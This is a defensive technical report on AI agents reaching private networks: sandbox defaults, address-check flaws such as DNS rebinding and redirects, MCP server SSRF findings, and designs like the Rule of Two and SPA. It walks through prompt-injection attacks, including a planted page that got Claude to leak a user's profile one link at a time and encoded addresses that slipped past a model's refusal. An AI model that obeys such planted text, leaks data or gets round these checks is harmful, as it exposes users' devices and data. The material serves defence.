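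Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It then sends the network traffic of shell commands through a proxy that allows only approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands outside the sandbox. An organisation that depends on the sandbox should change this default so that Claude Code stops instead.

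The sandbox's limits also apply only to shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic states that the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict WebFetch, which has its own permission rules. An operator who keeps internal hosts off that list still has to deny them to WebFetch separately. WebFetch runs a safety check on domains by default, according to Anthropic's *sandbox environments*, but users can switch the check off.

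Anthropic's API fetch tool can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, according to the rule quoted in Willison (2025). This stops the model from inventing an address with stolen data in it. But addresses in earlier search results and fetched pages count as having appeared, so the model can still open one that an attacker planted there. The tool can't reach the user's router because it runs on Anthropic's servers, but a fetch tool with the same rule on a home computer could.

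OpenAI's desktop and cloud browsers differ in the same way, because only the desktop one runs on the user's machine.

The environment an agent runs in can restrict access more than the agent itself does. Docker offers sandboxes for coding agents, and their default policy allows the public internet but blocks localhost, the main private ranges and cloud metadata. Claude Code could open the home router with one approval when running directly on a laptop, but inside such a sandbox it couldn't reach the router unless the operator changed the policy. The policy's list of blocked ranges doesn't include the shared range either, so it may leave Tailscale machines exposed.

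Defaults change quickly, so an operator should test the installed version of any product, including coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The operator can reuse the harmless page from the injection test, put one copy on localhost and another on a second machine, and ask the agent to open both with every tool it has. The operator should repeat the test after major updates, because OpenClaw's February release changed what agents could reach even for users who hadn't changed their settings.

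## Does blocking private addresses work?

Products that block access to private networks usually rely on an address check, code that inspects a web address and the network address behind it before a fetch tool may connect. A careful check stops most of the requests described so far. But checks are hard to write, and researchers have bypassed the ones in AutoGPT, OpenClaw and Pydantic AI. Even a perfect check covers only the tools that use it, and most agents also have tools that don't.

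### A sound check in seven steps

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that work together across the internet, warns that inspecting the text of an address isn't enough. It requires checks before the software looks up the host name, after the lookup, just before the connection and after every redirect. A complete check works like this:

1. Split the address into its scheme, host name, port and path. Refuse it if it is malformed or contains a user name or password.
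2. Refuse every scheme except http and https.
3. Look up the host name and collect all the network addresses it leads to.
4. Classify each of them, and refuse the request if any is private.
5. Connect to one of the addresses that passed, without looking up the name again.
6. If the server replies with a redirect, start again from step 1 with the new address.
7. If anything goes wrong along the way, refuse.

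The first step is to recognize disguised addresses. The same network address can be written in several ways, and a user name placed before the host name in a URL can look like a trusted site. The check and the downloading code should parse URLs the same way, because an attacker can exploit any URL that they parse differently.

The second step matters because some schemes don't use the network at all. A "file" address opens a document on the machine's own disk.

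The lookup is necessary because anyone who owns a domain can point it at 192.168.0.1. A name can also lead to several addresses. If the check covered only the first one, it might approve a public address while the software connected to a private one.

Repeating the address check after each redirect prevents the attack that worked on MLflow, where a public address passed the check and then redirected the request to the metadata service. Redirects can also leak login credentials. According to NVD, AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, used its own code to follow redirects and sent the user's credentials to the new site. A redirect from GitHub to an attacker's server could have exposed the user's GitHub credentials. Version 0.6.1 fixed this.

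It is easy to mishandle failures when blocking private addresses. Hermes Agent refuses a request when it can't look up the address, according to Nous Research. Claude's desktop app is less consistent. An organisation can make the app send its traffic through a proxy, and Anthropic says that requests fail if the proxy is unreachable. But if the organisation supplies the proxy settings as a script and the app can't download it, the app connects directly. Anthropic advises organisations that can't accept this to add rules on the network itself.

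A refusal can also reveal information about the network. On TicketOracle, the attacker learned from the assistant's answers which ports were open. *OpenAgenet* therefore says that a refusal should not repeat internal addresses or lookup results. The operator still needs to know what the check blocked, as linou518 did when the images went missing, so the details should go in a log that the model can't read.

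### Flaws in real checks

The praisonaiagents crawling tool had no check. OSV suggests code for one that restricts schemes, looks up the name, compares every resulting address with eight blocked ranges, and refuses the request if the lookup fails. It also tells developers to switch off redirects or check each one. But the eight ranges don't include the shared range, and the suggested function returns the original address to the downloading code, which looks up the name again, so a developer who copied the suggestion would skip step 5. The package's own fix may be better.

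#### Missing ranges

OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026) records that OpenClaw's web fetch tool blocked too few IPv4 ranges. For example, it let through addresses in 198.18.0.0/15. OSV rates the impact as low because an attacker gains nothing unless something responds in one of the unblocked ranges. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the flaw, and the project moved several parts of the program to one shared method of classifying addresses.

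That seems the right repair, since separate lists tend to drift apart. OpenClaw's *Network proxy*, a manual page, now gives operators a long starting list for their own firewalls. These are some of the entries that a short list is likely to miss:

| Range | Normal use | Why a check should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.0.0/8 | "This network" | Many systems treat 0.0.0.0 as the machine itself |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Internet providers, some VPNs | Tailscale machines; also Alibaba Cloud's metadata service |
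| 198.18.0.0/15 | Testing network equipment | Fake-IP proxies answer here |
| ::ffff:0:0/96 | IPv4 addresses in IPv6 notation | Can spell the home router's address |
| 64:ff9b::/96 | Lets IPv6-only machines reach IPv4 sites | Contains an IPv4 address, which may be private |
| 2002::/16 and 2001::/32 | Older ways of carrying IPv6 over IPv4 | Same reason |

For the last three rows, a good check extracts the IPv4 address and classifies it. Blocking all of 64:ff9b::/96 would stop some IPv6-only machines from reaching much of the public web.

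A developer can also allow only addresses that IANA's registries mark as globally reachable, so that any range the developer forgets stays blocked. This can still miss some internal services. Azure, for example, uses 168.63.129.16 for one, and that address looks public. OpenClaw tells operators to block any such addresses that their cloud provider documents.

#### DNS rebinding

In DNS rebinding, a name leads to one address during the check and to another during the connection. AutoGPT's check looked up the name properly and refused local addresses, but NVD explains how an attacker could still get past it:

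1. The attacker registers a domain and runs the DNS server that answers for it.
2. AutoGPT's check looks up the name. The attacker's server returns a harmless public address and says that the answer is valid for zero seconds.
3. The check approves the request and passes the name to the downloading code.
4. The first answer has already expired, so that code looks up the name again. This time the attacker's server returns a private address.
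5. AutoGPT connects to the private address.

Version 0.6.1 fixed this flaw too, in April 2025. The usual remedy is step 5 of the algorithm, which developers call pinning. The program saves the address that passed the check and connects to it, even if the DNS server later returns a different one.

Accepting only HTTPS also helps a lot. Before sending a request over HTTPS, the client checks that the server has a valid certificate for the domain in the address. A home router doesn't have one for the attacker's domain, so the connection fails before the router receives the request. Plain HTTP doesn't include this check, and many internal services use it.

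#### A proxy that undoes the pinning

OpenClaw pinned addresses, but OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) describes how an ordinary proxy setting could undo this. Many office machines have environment variables that tell programs to send web traffic through a proxy. When these were set, OpenClaw's web tools checked the destination and then passed the request to the proxy, which routed it without using the pinned address. An address supplied by a web page could therefore lead to any private service the proxy could reach.

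Version 2026.3.2 keeps the pinning for untrusted addresses unless the operator opts out. For older versions, OSV suggests removing the proxy variables or switching off the web tools. On a network that requires a proxy, removing the variables may leave the agent with no web access.

#### A click after the check

Checking the addresses an agent requests can miss private ones, because a web page can also send the browser to a new address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) describes this flaw in OpenClaw's browser, which refused to open private addresses directly. When the agent clicked or typed on an approved page, that page could send the browser to a private address after the check had finished. A later command from the agent could then read the private page. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7, and version 2026.5.18 fixed it.

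Controlling a browser's requests is harder than adding missing ranges to a blocklist. A fetch tool makes one request at a time, and the developer's code can inspect each one. A browser looks up names, follows redirects and runs the page's scripts by itself, so code outside the browser has to keep monitoring its requests after the agent acts.

#### A model that does the checking

TheLibrarian.io, an AI personal assistant, had a tool for reading public web pages. When the security company Mindgard asked it to open http://localhost, the model refused. Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io Internal Cloud Environment Access via web_fetch Tool* (2025) reports that encoded or less obvious versions of a private address got through, and that the tool then exposed internal information.

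Llama failed in a similar way on TicketOracle, where Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had written the allow-list into the prompt. A model may still detect that a request looks suspicious, which is useful. But ordinary code can easily convert every spelling of an address to one number, and it gives the same answer every time.

Developers keep making these mistakes. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a flaw in the page-fetching program mcp-fetch-server, in the two functions that validate the web address and the network address behind it. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.2. OffSeq knew of no attacks when it published the record.

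### MCP servers bring their own fetch tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to use outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that provides them. If the server opens web addresses, its own code sends the requests, so the agent's address check doesn't inspect them.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, found SSRF flaws in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five organisations fixed them.

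A Google server that connects agents to databases had a flaw, CVE-2026-14540, with a severity score of 8.0. The server didn't check the destination address of its web requests or properly restrict redirects, so a crafted parameter could send a request to an internal service. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

JPMorgan adapted its documentation-search server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. JPMorgan's version has two tools that fetch content. According to Mohiuddin, one compared addresses with an allow-list, but the other opened any address it received. An operator who tested only the first tool would have concluded that the server was safe.

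Mohiuddin also says that five MCP servers run by the US federal government still have unfixed findings, including one for veterans' claims.

In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. He regards the five fixes as confirmation. They show that large organisations with security teams make this mistake. But he was looking for it, and five positive findings can't show how common it is without the number of servers he examined. SSRF was also widespread in ordinary web software long before MCP, so the findings would also fit a more ordinary explanation, that developers often forget to check addresses.

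His draft for the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes a tool that tests an MCP server with three requests. The first goes to an outside machine the tester controls, the second is redirected to a restricted address, and the third goes straight to the metadata service. He claims success only on test programs built to contain the flaw.

### How common are these flaws?

Estimates for MCP servers differ widely.

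In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July and found signs of SSRF in 29 (7%). Padilla called each tool that accepts an address and told it to open a cloud metadata service. The signs were a reply that took more than five seconds longer than normal or text that looked like metadata.

The timing evidence is weaker than Padilla suggests. In the published example, a server called epwforge took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of 0.3, and Padilla concludes that cloud credentials were reachable. A metadata service normally answers in milliseconds, so a twelve-second wait looks more like a failed connection. That would show that the server tried the address, but not that anything answered. Padilla did not retrieve any metadata, for good ethical reasons. Padilla also says that the counts for each type of flaw are estimates.

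CloudSEK, a security company, cites a much higher figure from BlueRock Security, which analysed over 7,000 MCP servers and called 36.7% of them vulnerable to SSRF. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, cites an industry estimate of up to 30%.

SSRF makes up a smaller share of the flaws in studies that looked for every kind. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI models to search the code of 19,000 MCP servers, then reviewed a sample of the warnings by hand. They estimate that between 3.1% and 8.6% of the projects contain an exploitable flaw of any kind. SSRF ranked below the third most common type, which made up 19% of the confirmed flaws. On these figures, fewer than about 1.6% of projects would have an exploitable SSRF flaw.

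Even their total may be slightly high, because they applied a rate for warnings to a count of projects. Of the 2,287 warnings they sampled, 93 (4.1%) were genuine, and they multiplied that rate by the 19,000 projects to get about 770. Multiplying it by the number of warnings, just over 15,000, gives about 610.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 official vulnerability records and confirmed 24 as MCP flaws. Most of them let an attacker run commands or open files outside the permitted folder.

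| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BlueRock, cited by CloudSEK | Over 7,000 servers | 36.7% vulnerable to SSRF |
| *MCP-38* | Industry tests | Up to 30% vulnerable to SSRF |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 7% with signs of SSRF |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Code of 19,000 servers | 3.1% to 8.6% with any exploitable flaw; SSRF not in the top three types |
| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 24 confirmed flaws | Mostly types other than SSRF |

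Much of the gap probably exists because the studies define a flaw differently. A scan that flags every tool without an address check will include many that can't reach anything valuable, and a reviewer who asks what an attacker would gain will dismiss most of those. The totals also include servers that never open a web address, so the rate among those that do must be higher.

These figures don't show whether a particular server is safe. A server's description isn't a reliable guide either, because some servers fetch addresses as a minor part of another job. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which searched the code of MCP servers for flaws, lists SSRF in one that finds websites' icons. An operator should look for any tool that accepts an address and try the harmless private page on each one.

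### What "off" leaves open

The setting that blocks private addresses may not cover all of the agent's own tools either. Nous Research is unusually open about this and publishes a table of what still works in Hermes Agent when `allow_private_urls` is off. The main rows come down to this:

| Route | What happens to a private address |
|---|---|
| Page reader, image fetches, media downloads | Hermes Agent refuses it |
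| Cloud browser, default settings | It opens, in a second browser on the operator's machine |
| Cloud browser with `auto_local_for_private_urls` off | Hermes Agent refuses it |
| Local browser, with the terminal on the same machine | It opens |
| Local browser, with the terminal in Docker or on another machine | Hermes Agent refuses it |
| Terminal on the operator's machine | It opens |

The second row is the most surprising. An operator might choose a cloud browser to keep the agent off the home network, but by default Hermes Agent opens private addresses in a local browser because the cloud browser can't reach them. This helps developers test sites on localhost. On a rented server, though, it lets the agent open the server's own loopback services and whatever else is on that network. Nous Research tells operators who don't want this to turn off `auto_local_for_private_urls`.

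Nous Research defends the fourth row by saying that the browser "reaches nothing the terminal can't." That is true, but it doesn't help someone who turned private access off to protect a storage box. The approval prompts for dangerous commands don't solve this either, because they mainly cover destructive commands, and a plain request to a private address doesn't trigger one.

Hermes Agent's block on cloud metadata can also fail in the browser. It checks only the addresses that the agent writes out, so it misses one that a script assembles while running. It also doesn't monitor what the browser does next, so a public page can redirect it to the metadata service. Nous Research therefore tells operators on cloud machines to require version 2 of the metadata service, set the hop limit to 1 and add a firewall rule.

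OpenClaw's browser again blocks private addresses by default, and it now also checks pages that open after a click. But OpenClaw says these checks are "not a network firewall." They can miss later steps in a chain of redirects, the first request from a pop-up window, requests from Service Workers (scripts that a website leaves running in the background), and requests from page code that waits until OpenClaw has stopped monitoring the page.

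OpenClaw also checks the address where the browser ends up, which can stop the agent from reading a private page. But by then the browser has already sent the request, so the check can't prevent anything that opening the address triggers, such as deleting a user or switching on a heater.

### What only a network rule can do

A firewall checks the numeric destination address on each packet, the small unit in which data travels. It does this regardless of how the web address was spelled or which redirect or DNS answer led there. A rule that blocks packets to 192.168.0.0/16 therefore applies equally to the fetch tool, the browser, the terminal and a newly installed MCP server.

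Oliveira and Fiser name firewall rules as a way to stop attackers from exploiting SSRF. *Otto Support*, an account of flaws in MCP servers by the security company Bishop Fox, recommends both checking destinations and dividing the network into separate parts.

OpenClaw can also send its traffic through a proxy that the operator runs with its own rules. The proxy looks up the hostname and checks the resulting address immediately before connecting, which leaves much less room for DNS rebinding. OpenClaw describes the proxy's policy as "the actual security boundary," but it can't check whether that policy is adequate.

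OpenClaw includes a command to test whether the proxy blocks private addresses. The command starts a temporary page containing a random token on the agent's own machine, then tries to open the page through the proxy. If the token comes back, the proxy has let through a request it should have refused. This is better than trying a private address and seeing an error, because an address where nothing is listening produces an error even if the proxy doesn't block it.

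The proxy only helps with traffic that goes through it. OpenClaw sends its own web requests through the proxy, but other programs that the agent starts may ignore the proxy setting and connect directly. The operator can prevent this with a firewall rule that lets the agent's machine or container connect only to the proxy.

| Problem | Can code inside the agent fix it? | Does a firewall rule stop it? |
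|---|---|---|
| Missing range | Yes, with a complete list | Only if the firewall's own list is complete |
| DNS rebinding | Yes, by pinning | Yes |
| Proxy that undoes the pinning | Yes | Only if the rule also covers the proxy's connections |
| Click that leads to a private page | Partly | Yes |
| Disguised address that fools the model | Yes, with ordinary code | Yes |
| MCP server without a check | No, its author has to fix it | Yes |
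| Request from the terminal | Not reliably | Yes |
| Request to a service on the same machine | Yes, in tools that use the check | Only with a rule on that machine |

The last row shows the main weakness of network rules. A request to localhost never leaves the machine, so it doesn't pass through the office firewall. By default, it also bypasses OpenClaw's proxy. To protect a database on the developer's laptop, the operator must either add a rule on the laptop itself or run the agent in a container or virtual machine with its own loopback address.

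Devices on the same home Wi-Fi network usually connect to each other without passing through the router's firewall, so a rule on the router wouldn't keep Nora's agent away from her storage box. A rule on her laptop would, unless the agent can get administrator rights and delete it.

Code inside the agent can also check where an address came from. It can accept a model server's address from the configuration file and refuse the same address when a web page supplies it. The two connections look identical to a firewall, so it would have to allow both or block both.

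The two kinds of protection are therefore worth combining, and neither takes much effort. If an operator can manage only one, the choice depends on the agent's tools. An agent with a terminal needs the network rule, because no check on web addresses will contain it. If the agent has only a simple fetch tool and runs beside an unprotected database, a good address check protects better than a firewall at the edge of the network.

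## Can access be limited to the places that need it?

An operator can usually limit an agent's access without closing the whole private network. The operator can restrict which hosts the agent reaches, what it reads beforehand and what it sends out, and can require a person's approval for some actions.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted hosts | Requests to every other private host | Injected requests to the listed hosts | Adding each new host by hand |
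| Separate agents for the web and the private network | Web pages giving instructions to the agent with private access | False data from the web, and text planted inside the private network | Tasks that mix the two get slower or fail |
| Limits on outgoing data | Most theft of data the agent has read | Changes to private devices and records | Some links and pages don't open |
| Approval by a person | Requests the person recognises as wrong | Requests the person approves out of habit | Interruptions |
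| Separate network segment | Requests to devices outside the segment | Devices inside it, and the agent's own machine | Setting up the router or firewall |
| Passwords on local services | Requests from an agent that isn't logged in | Saved logins, default passwords and flaws that skip the login | Logging in |

### Permission for single hosts

Suppose Nora keeps her shopping list on a home server called lists.home and wants the agent to add the lasagne ingredients. The agent needs to reach that server and nothing else on her network.

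OpenClaw's browser supports this kind of exception. The operator leaves `dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork` off and adds the server's name to `allowedHostnames`. A second list, `blockedHostnames`, overrides every exception, so if Nora allows `*.home`, she can still block `router.home`.

These entries specify hosts but not ports, so a developer who allows localhost to test a site on port 3000 probably also gives the agent access to the Elasticsearch database on port 9200.

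If the agent can reach only lists.home, the recipe comment can't send it to the storage box. A comment can still send it to the shopping list, because the list of hosts limits where the agent can go, not who chooses the destination. The attacker doesn't need to know the server's name. He can write "open the user's shopping list", and the model may fill in the address.

The capabilities of the listed hosts therefore matter more than their number. If a host serves a read-only page, an injected request can at most bring that page's text into the agent's context, and the attacker still has to get the text out. A single request to an admin panel may be enough to do harm, as when opening an address on TicketOracle deleted a user.

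A company could give its agent a read-only copy of the wiki pages it needs instead of the wiki itself. The copy needs its own host name, because a list of hosts can't allow /docs and block /admin on the same server. The company could instead put a small program in front of the wiki that passes on only GET requests for certain pages.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The harm from an injected request also depends on what else the agent can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent lacks any one of these, an attacker can't use it to steal data.

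A fetch tool for the public web already provides two of the three things an attacker needs to steal private data. It reads pages written by strangers, and it can send data to whoever runs a site through the address it opens. Allowing it to reach private networks adds the third, which is access to the private data itself.

But the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker can delete a user or switch on a heater without sending any data out, so an operator who blocks every way to send data out is still exposed to these attacks. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap and credits Meta with closing it.

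Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or its actions must be checked in some other reliable way.

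Because the rule includes the words "change state", an agent that reads recipes and can switch a heater on or off has all three properties, even if it can't send data to strangers. The rule therefore forbids it to run unsupervised.

Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison objected that its diagram labelled an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) as "safe", though such an agent may do damage without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

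Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but the operator still has the hard task of deciding what counts as sensitive. A smart plug holds no secrets, but it is sensitive if it powers a heater. On a private network, it is safer to treat every device as sensitive until someone has checked what it does.

Operators can also misjudge whether C applies. A tool that sends only GET requests can still make changes, and a chat reply can leak data, as it did with the user records on TicketOracle. A public-facing gateway can always leak data through its replies, so the operator has to remove A or B. If strangers can write to the agent, the operator can't remove A and has to remove B.

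### Two agents instead of one

Nora could follow the rule by splitting the work between two agents, one that reads the recipe without access to her network and one that updates the shopping list without access to the web. The first agent returns a list of ingredients, which ordinary code checks and passes to the second.

The protection depends on that check. A free-text summary from the first agent may contain the attacker's instructions, but there is no room for them if the code accepts only a quantity and an ingredient from a fixed list. Nora may still end up with forty kilos of saffron on her list, because the check can't detect a dishonest recipe.

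Separating the agents also doesn't protect against text that strangers have placed inside the private network, such as Reco's note in a customer record. Support tickets and shared inboxes carry the same risk.

Meta describes a similar approach that uses a single session. The agent browses the internet, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems with communication disabled. This would stop text planted on a web page from making the agent send the company's data out. But that text remains in the agent's context after the switch, so it could still make the agent open an address that deletes something. The operator would have to disable changes as well as communication, or start the second stage in a new session that contains only checked data.

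Some tasks are harder to split than others. Copying ingredients is easy to split, but investigating an error by alternating between public documentation and an internal log is much harder, because each finding changes what the agent needs to look up next.

### Tracking where data came from

Software can also keep trusted and untrusted data apart within one agent. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, present a design published in August that works like this:

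1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
2. Ordinary code gives every value in the plan a secrecy level and a trust level.
3. The code compares each step with the limits the operator has set for each tool. If a tool would receive data it shouldn't, SPA rejects the whole plan.
4. The software runs the approved plan exactly as written. Where the plan calls for it, a second model with no tools extracts facts from untrusted text.
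5. SPA stores the results with their labels. For later requests, the planning model gets a description of each result but not its content, so a poisoned memory can't give it instructions.

Write *C* for secrecy and *I* for trust. Data may pass from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*d*).

A value that depends on several others gets the highest secrecy label and the lowest trust label among them, so a summary of an untrusted page is also untrusted. A step that runs only if some condition holds also inherits the condition's labels.

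Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 on Nora's laptop. The recipe page is public and untrusted (*C* = 0, *I* = 0), while the storage box's list of files is private and trusted (*C* = 1, *I* = 1). The tool for public websites may receive only public data, so SPA won't pass it the list of files. The tool for private addresses accepts only trusted input, so SPA blocks it from using an address from the recipe comment. This rule applies even when no data would leave the house, so it protects a heater as well as a tax return.

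The same rule could also block Nora's own task. The ingredients come from an untrusted page, so SPA would not write them to the shopping list if the shopping list tool required trusted input. Nora could lower the requirement for that tool, since a false ingredient does little harm there, and keep it for everything else.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, chat, travel and banking tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. They also built a version that spreads each of the 97 tasks over several requests. They used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, for planning.

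| Test | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single request, planning first | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request, planning first and labels | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, planning first | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, planning first and labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

When planning came first, the labels added little protection. In the single-request test, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without labels and none with them, but adding the labels cut the share of completed tasks almost in half. SPA rejected about 53% of the plans in that test, typically because they would have sent data from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input.

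The labels may be more valuable than they appear from these numbers. The attack mostly planted instructions in tool results, and a planner that never sees those results can't obey the instructions. Labels matter more when the plan is correct but the attacker supplies a value in it, such as the account number on an invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack barely tested planted text that takes effect only on a later request. Two of the attack successes recorded with labels in the several-request test were also doubtful, because SPA had rejected the plan in both cases.

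The study has no ordinary agent for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much it helped to plan first. It also used a single fixed attack. Willison describes an October 2025 paper in which researchers kept adjusting their attacks against 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the reported attack success rates for most had originally been near zero. SPA should hold up better than defences that try to recognise malicious text, because its checks don't depend on how the attacker words the instructions. Still, its guarantees depend on the operator assigning the right labels.

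SPA is a research design, and its test didn't involve private addresses. It also relies on a plan written in advance, which works for "add this recipe to my list" but not for open-ended research, where the agent has to read one page before it can decide what to open next.

### Limits on outgoing data

OpenAI restricts the web addresses that ChatGPT opens without asking. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the complete address, not just the site, because any part of the address can carry data out. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. If the crawler has recorded an address, the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

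An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. A similar check on a home agent would probably flag most private addresses too, since an outside crawler can't visit them, but it would also warn about every legitimate visit to the wiki.

Claude's chat app has a different rule. Its `web_fetch` tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. In practice, it also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, explains how Ayush Paul used this in July 2026:

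1. Paul built a fake coffee shop website that showed its malicious page only to Claude.
2. The page said that AI assistants had to identify themselves by finding their user's profile, one letter at a time.
3. It offered a link for each letter. Claude chose the first letter of the user's name, and the next page offered links for the next letter.
4. Paul's server recorded which links Claude opened.

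The links Claude chose spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, even though Claude never invented an address. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. As a result, Claude can no longer use that tool to browse a site from link to link.

Choosing one of *n* links can leak up to log₂ *n* bits, so *k* choices can leak at most *k* × log₂ *n*. With 26 links, each choice leaks about 4.7 bits, or one letter. With 1,024 links per page, each choice leaks 10 bits, and 24 choices are enough to leak a random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols.

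Capping the number of fetches therefore helps. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes an example of Anthropic's developer tool with a maximum of five fetches. If the agent uses the first to open the attacker's page, it has four left. With 1,024 links on each page, each choice of link reveals 10 bits, so four choices reveal 40 bits, enough for a short name but not for the key.

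dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, argues that Anthropic closed one channel without changing the underlying condition, because even a GET request carries information outward. That seems right. A fetch tool that can contact a site the attacker controls will always reveal something, if only the fact that it visited.

Allow-lists avoid this if no site on the list lets a stranger collect data, but Willison reports several lists that failed:

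| Product | Permitted site | How the data could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own API | The agent uploaded files using the attacker's API key |
| Google Antigravity | webhook.site | Anyone can use the site to record incoming requests |
| Superhuman | docs.google.com | The agent's request filled in the attacker's Google Form |
| Salesforce Agentforce | An expired Salesforce domain | Researchers registered the domain themselves |

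OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, which has been rolling out to personal accounts since June 2026. It limits outgoing requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. OpenAI intends it for people at higher risk and says it disables some features. The mode doesn't stop planted text from influencing an answer.

### Asking a person

Chrome's Local Network Access prompt is the most widely deployed way of asking a person for permission to reach private addresses. Chrome for Developers announced it in June 2025, and its scope has since grown.

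| Chrome version | Change |
|---|---|
| 138, mid-2025 | Users can switch the prompt on for testing |
| 142, October 2025 | On by default for requests from scripts, for images and other parts of a page, and for frames |
| 145, early 2026 | Separate permissions for the local network and the user's own machine |
| 147, April 2026 | WebSockets, and frames that a Service Worker sends to a new address |

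Chrome had planned to launch the prompt in version 141, but Thompson (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, postponed it by one version because of a bug that could break the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks on Android. Chao (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, announced the separate permissions, which let a user allow a website to contact a printer without exposing the databases on the laptop. Version 147 also fixed CVE-2026-5881, a flaw that let a malicious page bypass the restrictions, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026).

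Some connections do not trigger the permission prompt. MDN lists WebTransport and WebRTC, two other ways for a page to exchange data, as needing permission, but OpenReplay, which makes tools for web developers, says Chrome does not cover either yet. Android apps that display web pages through WebView, the system's built-in component, get the permission automatically.

The largest exception for agents is navigation of the main page. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) confirms that Chrome doesn't restrict it at all. An agent can therefore open the router's settings without a prompt, and a malicious page can send its own tab to a private address. The agent can then read the response, and the request may already have changed something.

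Extensions are another exception. Microsoft says that Edge, which is also built on Chromium, lets extensions with the necessary permissions contact the local network freely, and that it has no plans to change this. Some agents, including Claude for Chrome, are extensions, so if Chrome treats extensions the same way, requests that these agents send directly won't cause a prompt either.

So the permission prompt helps mainly when a script on the page sends the request by itself, and even then someone has to answer it. An agent that sees only the contents of web pages can't click the prompt, because it is part of the browser's interface. An agent that controls the whole desktop can click "Allow", and a malicious page can contain instructions to do so. Developers who automate a browser can usually grant permissions in advance.

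Asking a person may not produce a better answer. The prompt lets users approve a website, but not a particular request. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* tells users that clicking "Allow" lets the site connect to their local devices, so one click may cover the storage box as well as the printer. Ordinary sites also trigger prompts. Chromium measured WebSocket connections to private addresses on roughly 0.1% of page loads and noted that some websites use them to detect fraud.

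Approval prompts inside agents can show the exact address, but people often approve them without thinking. Willison reports an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software decides which actions to let through. It would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions, and since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. If repeated attempts in a scenario tend to end the same way, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, even for attacks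 of the kind tested.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he wants more independent evidence. His example is a software package that tells the agent to run a harmless-looking setup command, which then steals data.

Users should make better decisions about access requests if they get fewer of them. An agent could ask only the first time it tries to contact a private host, and show the full address and the name of the page it has just read. Nora would see such a request perhaps twice a year, and one that appeared while she was collecting lasagne ingredients would look strange.

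### Segments, proxies and passwords

Network measures can limit an agent's access even when nobody notices a strange request. One such measure is to put the agent on its own segment, a part of the network that a router or firewall keeps separate from the rest. Many home routers can create a guest network, whose devices can reach the internet but not the household's other devices. If Nora ran her agent on an old laptop connected to the guest network, the agent couldn't reach the storage box, whatever tool it used.

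It couldn't reach the printer or the shopping list either, unless she added an exception. Some routers also let guests open the settings page, so she should check whether hers does. In an office, the network staff can create a segment for agents and open only the connections their jobs require. The agent can still reach every service on its own machine, so a developer shouldn't keep valuable databases there.

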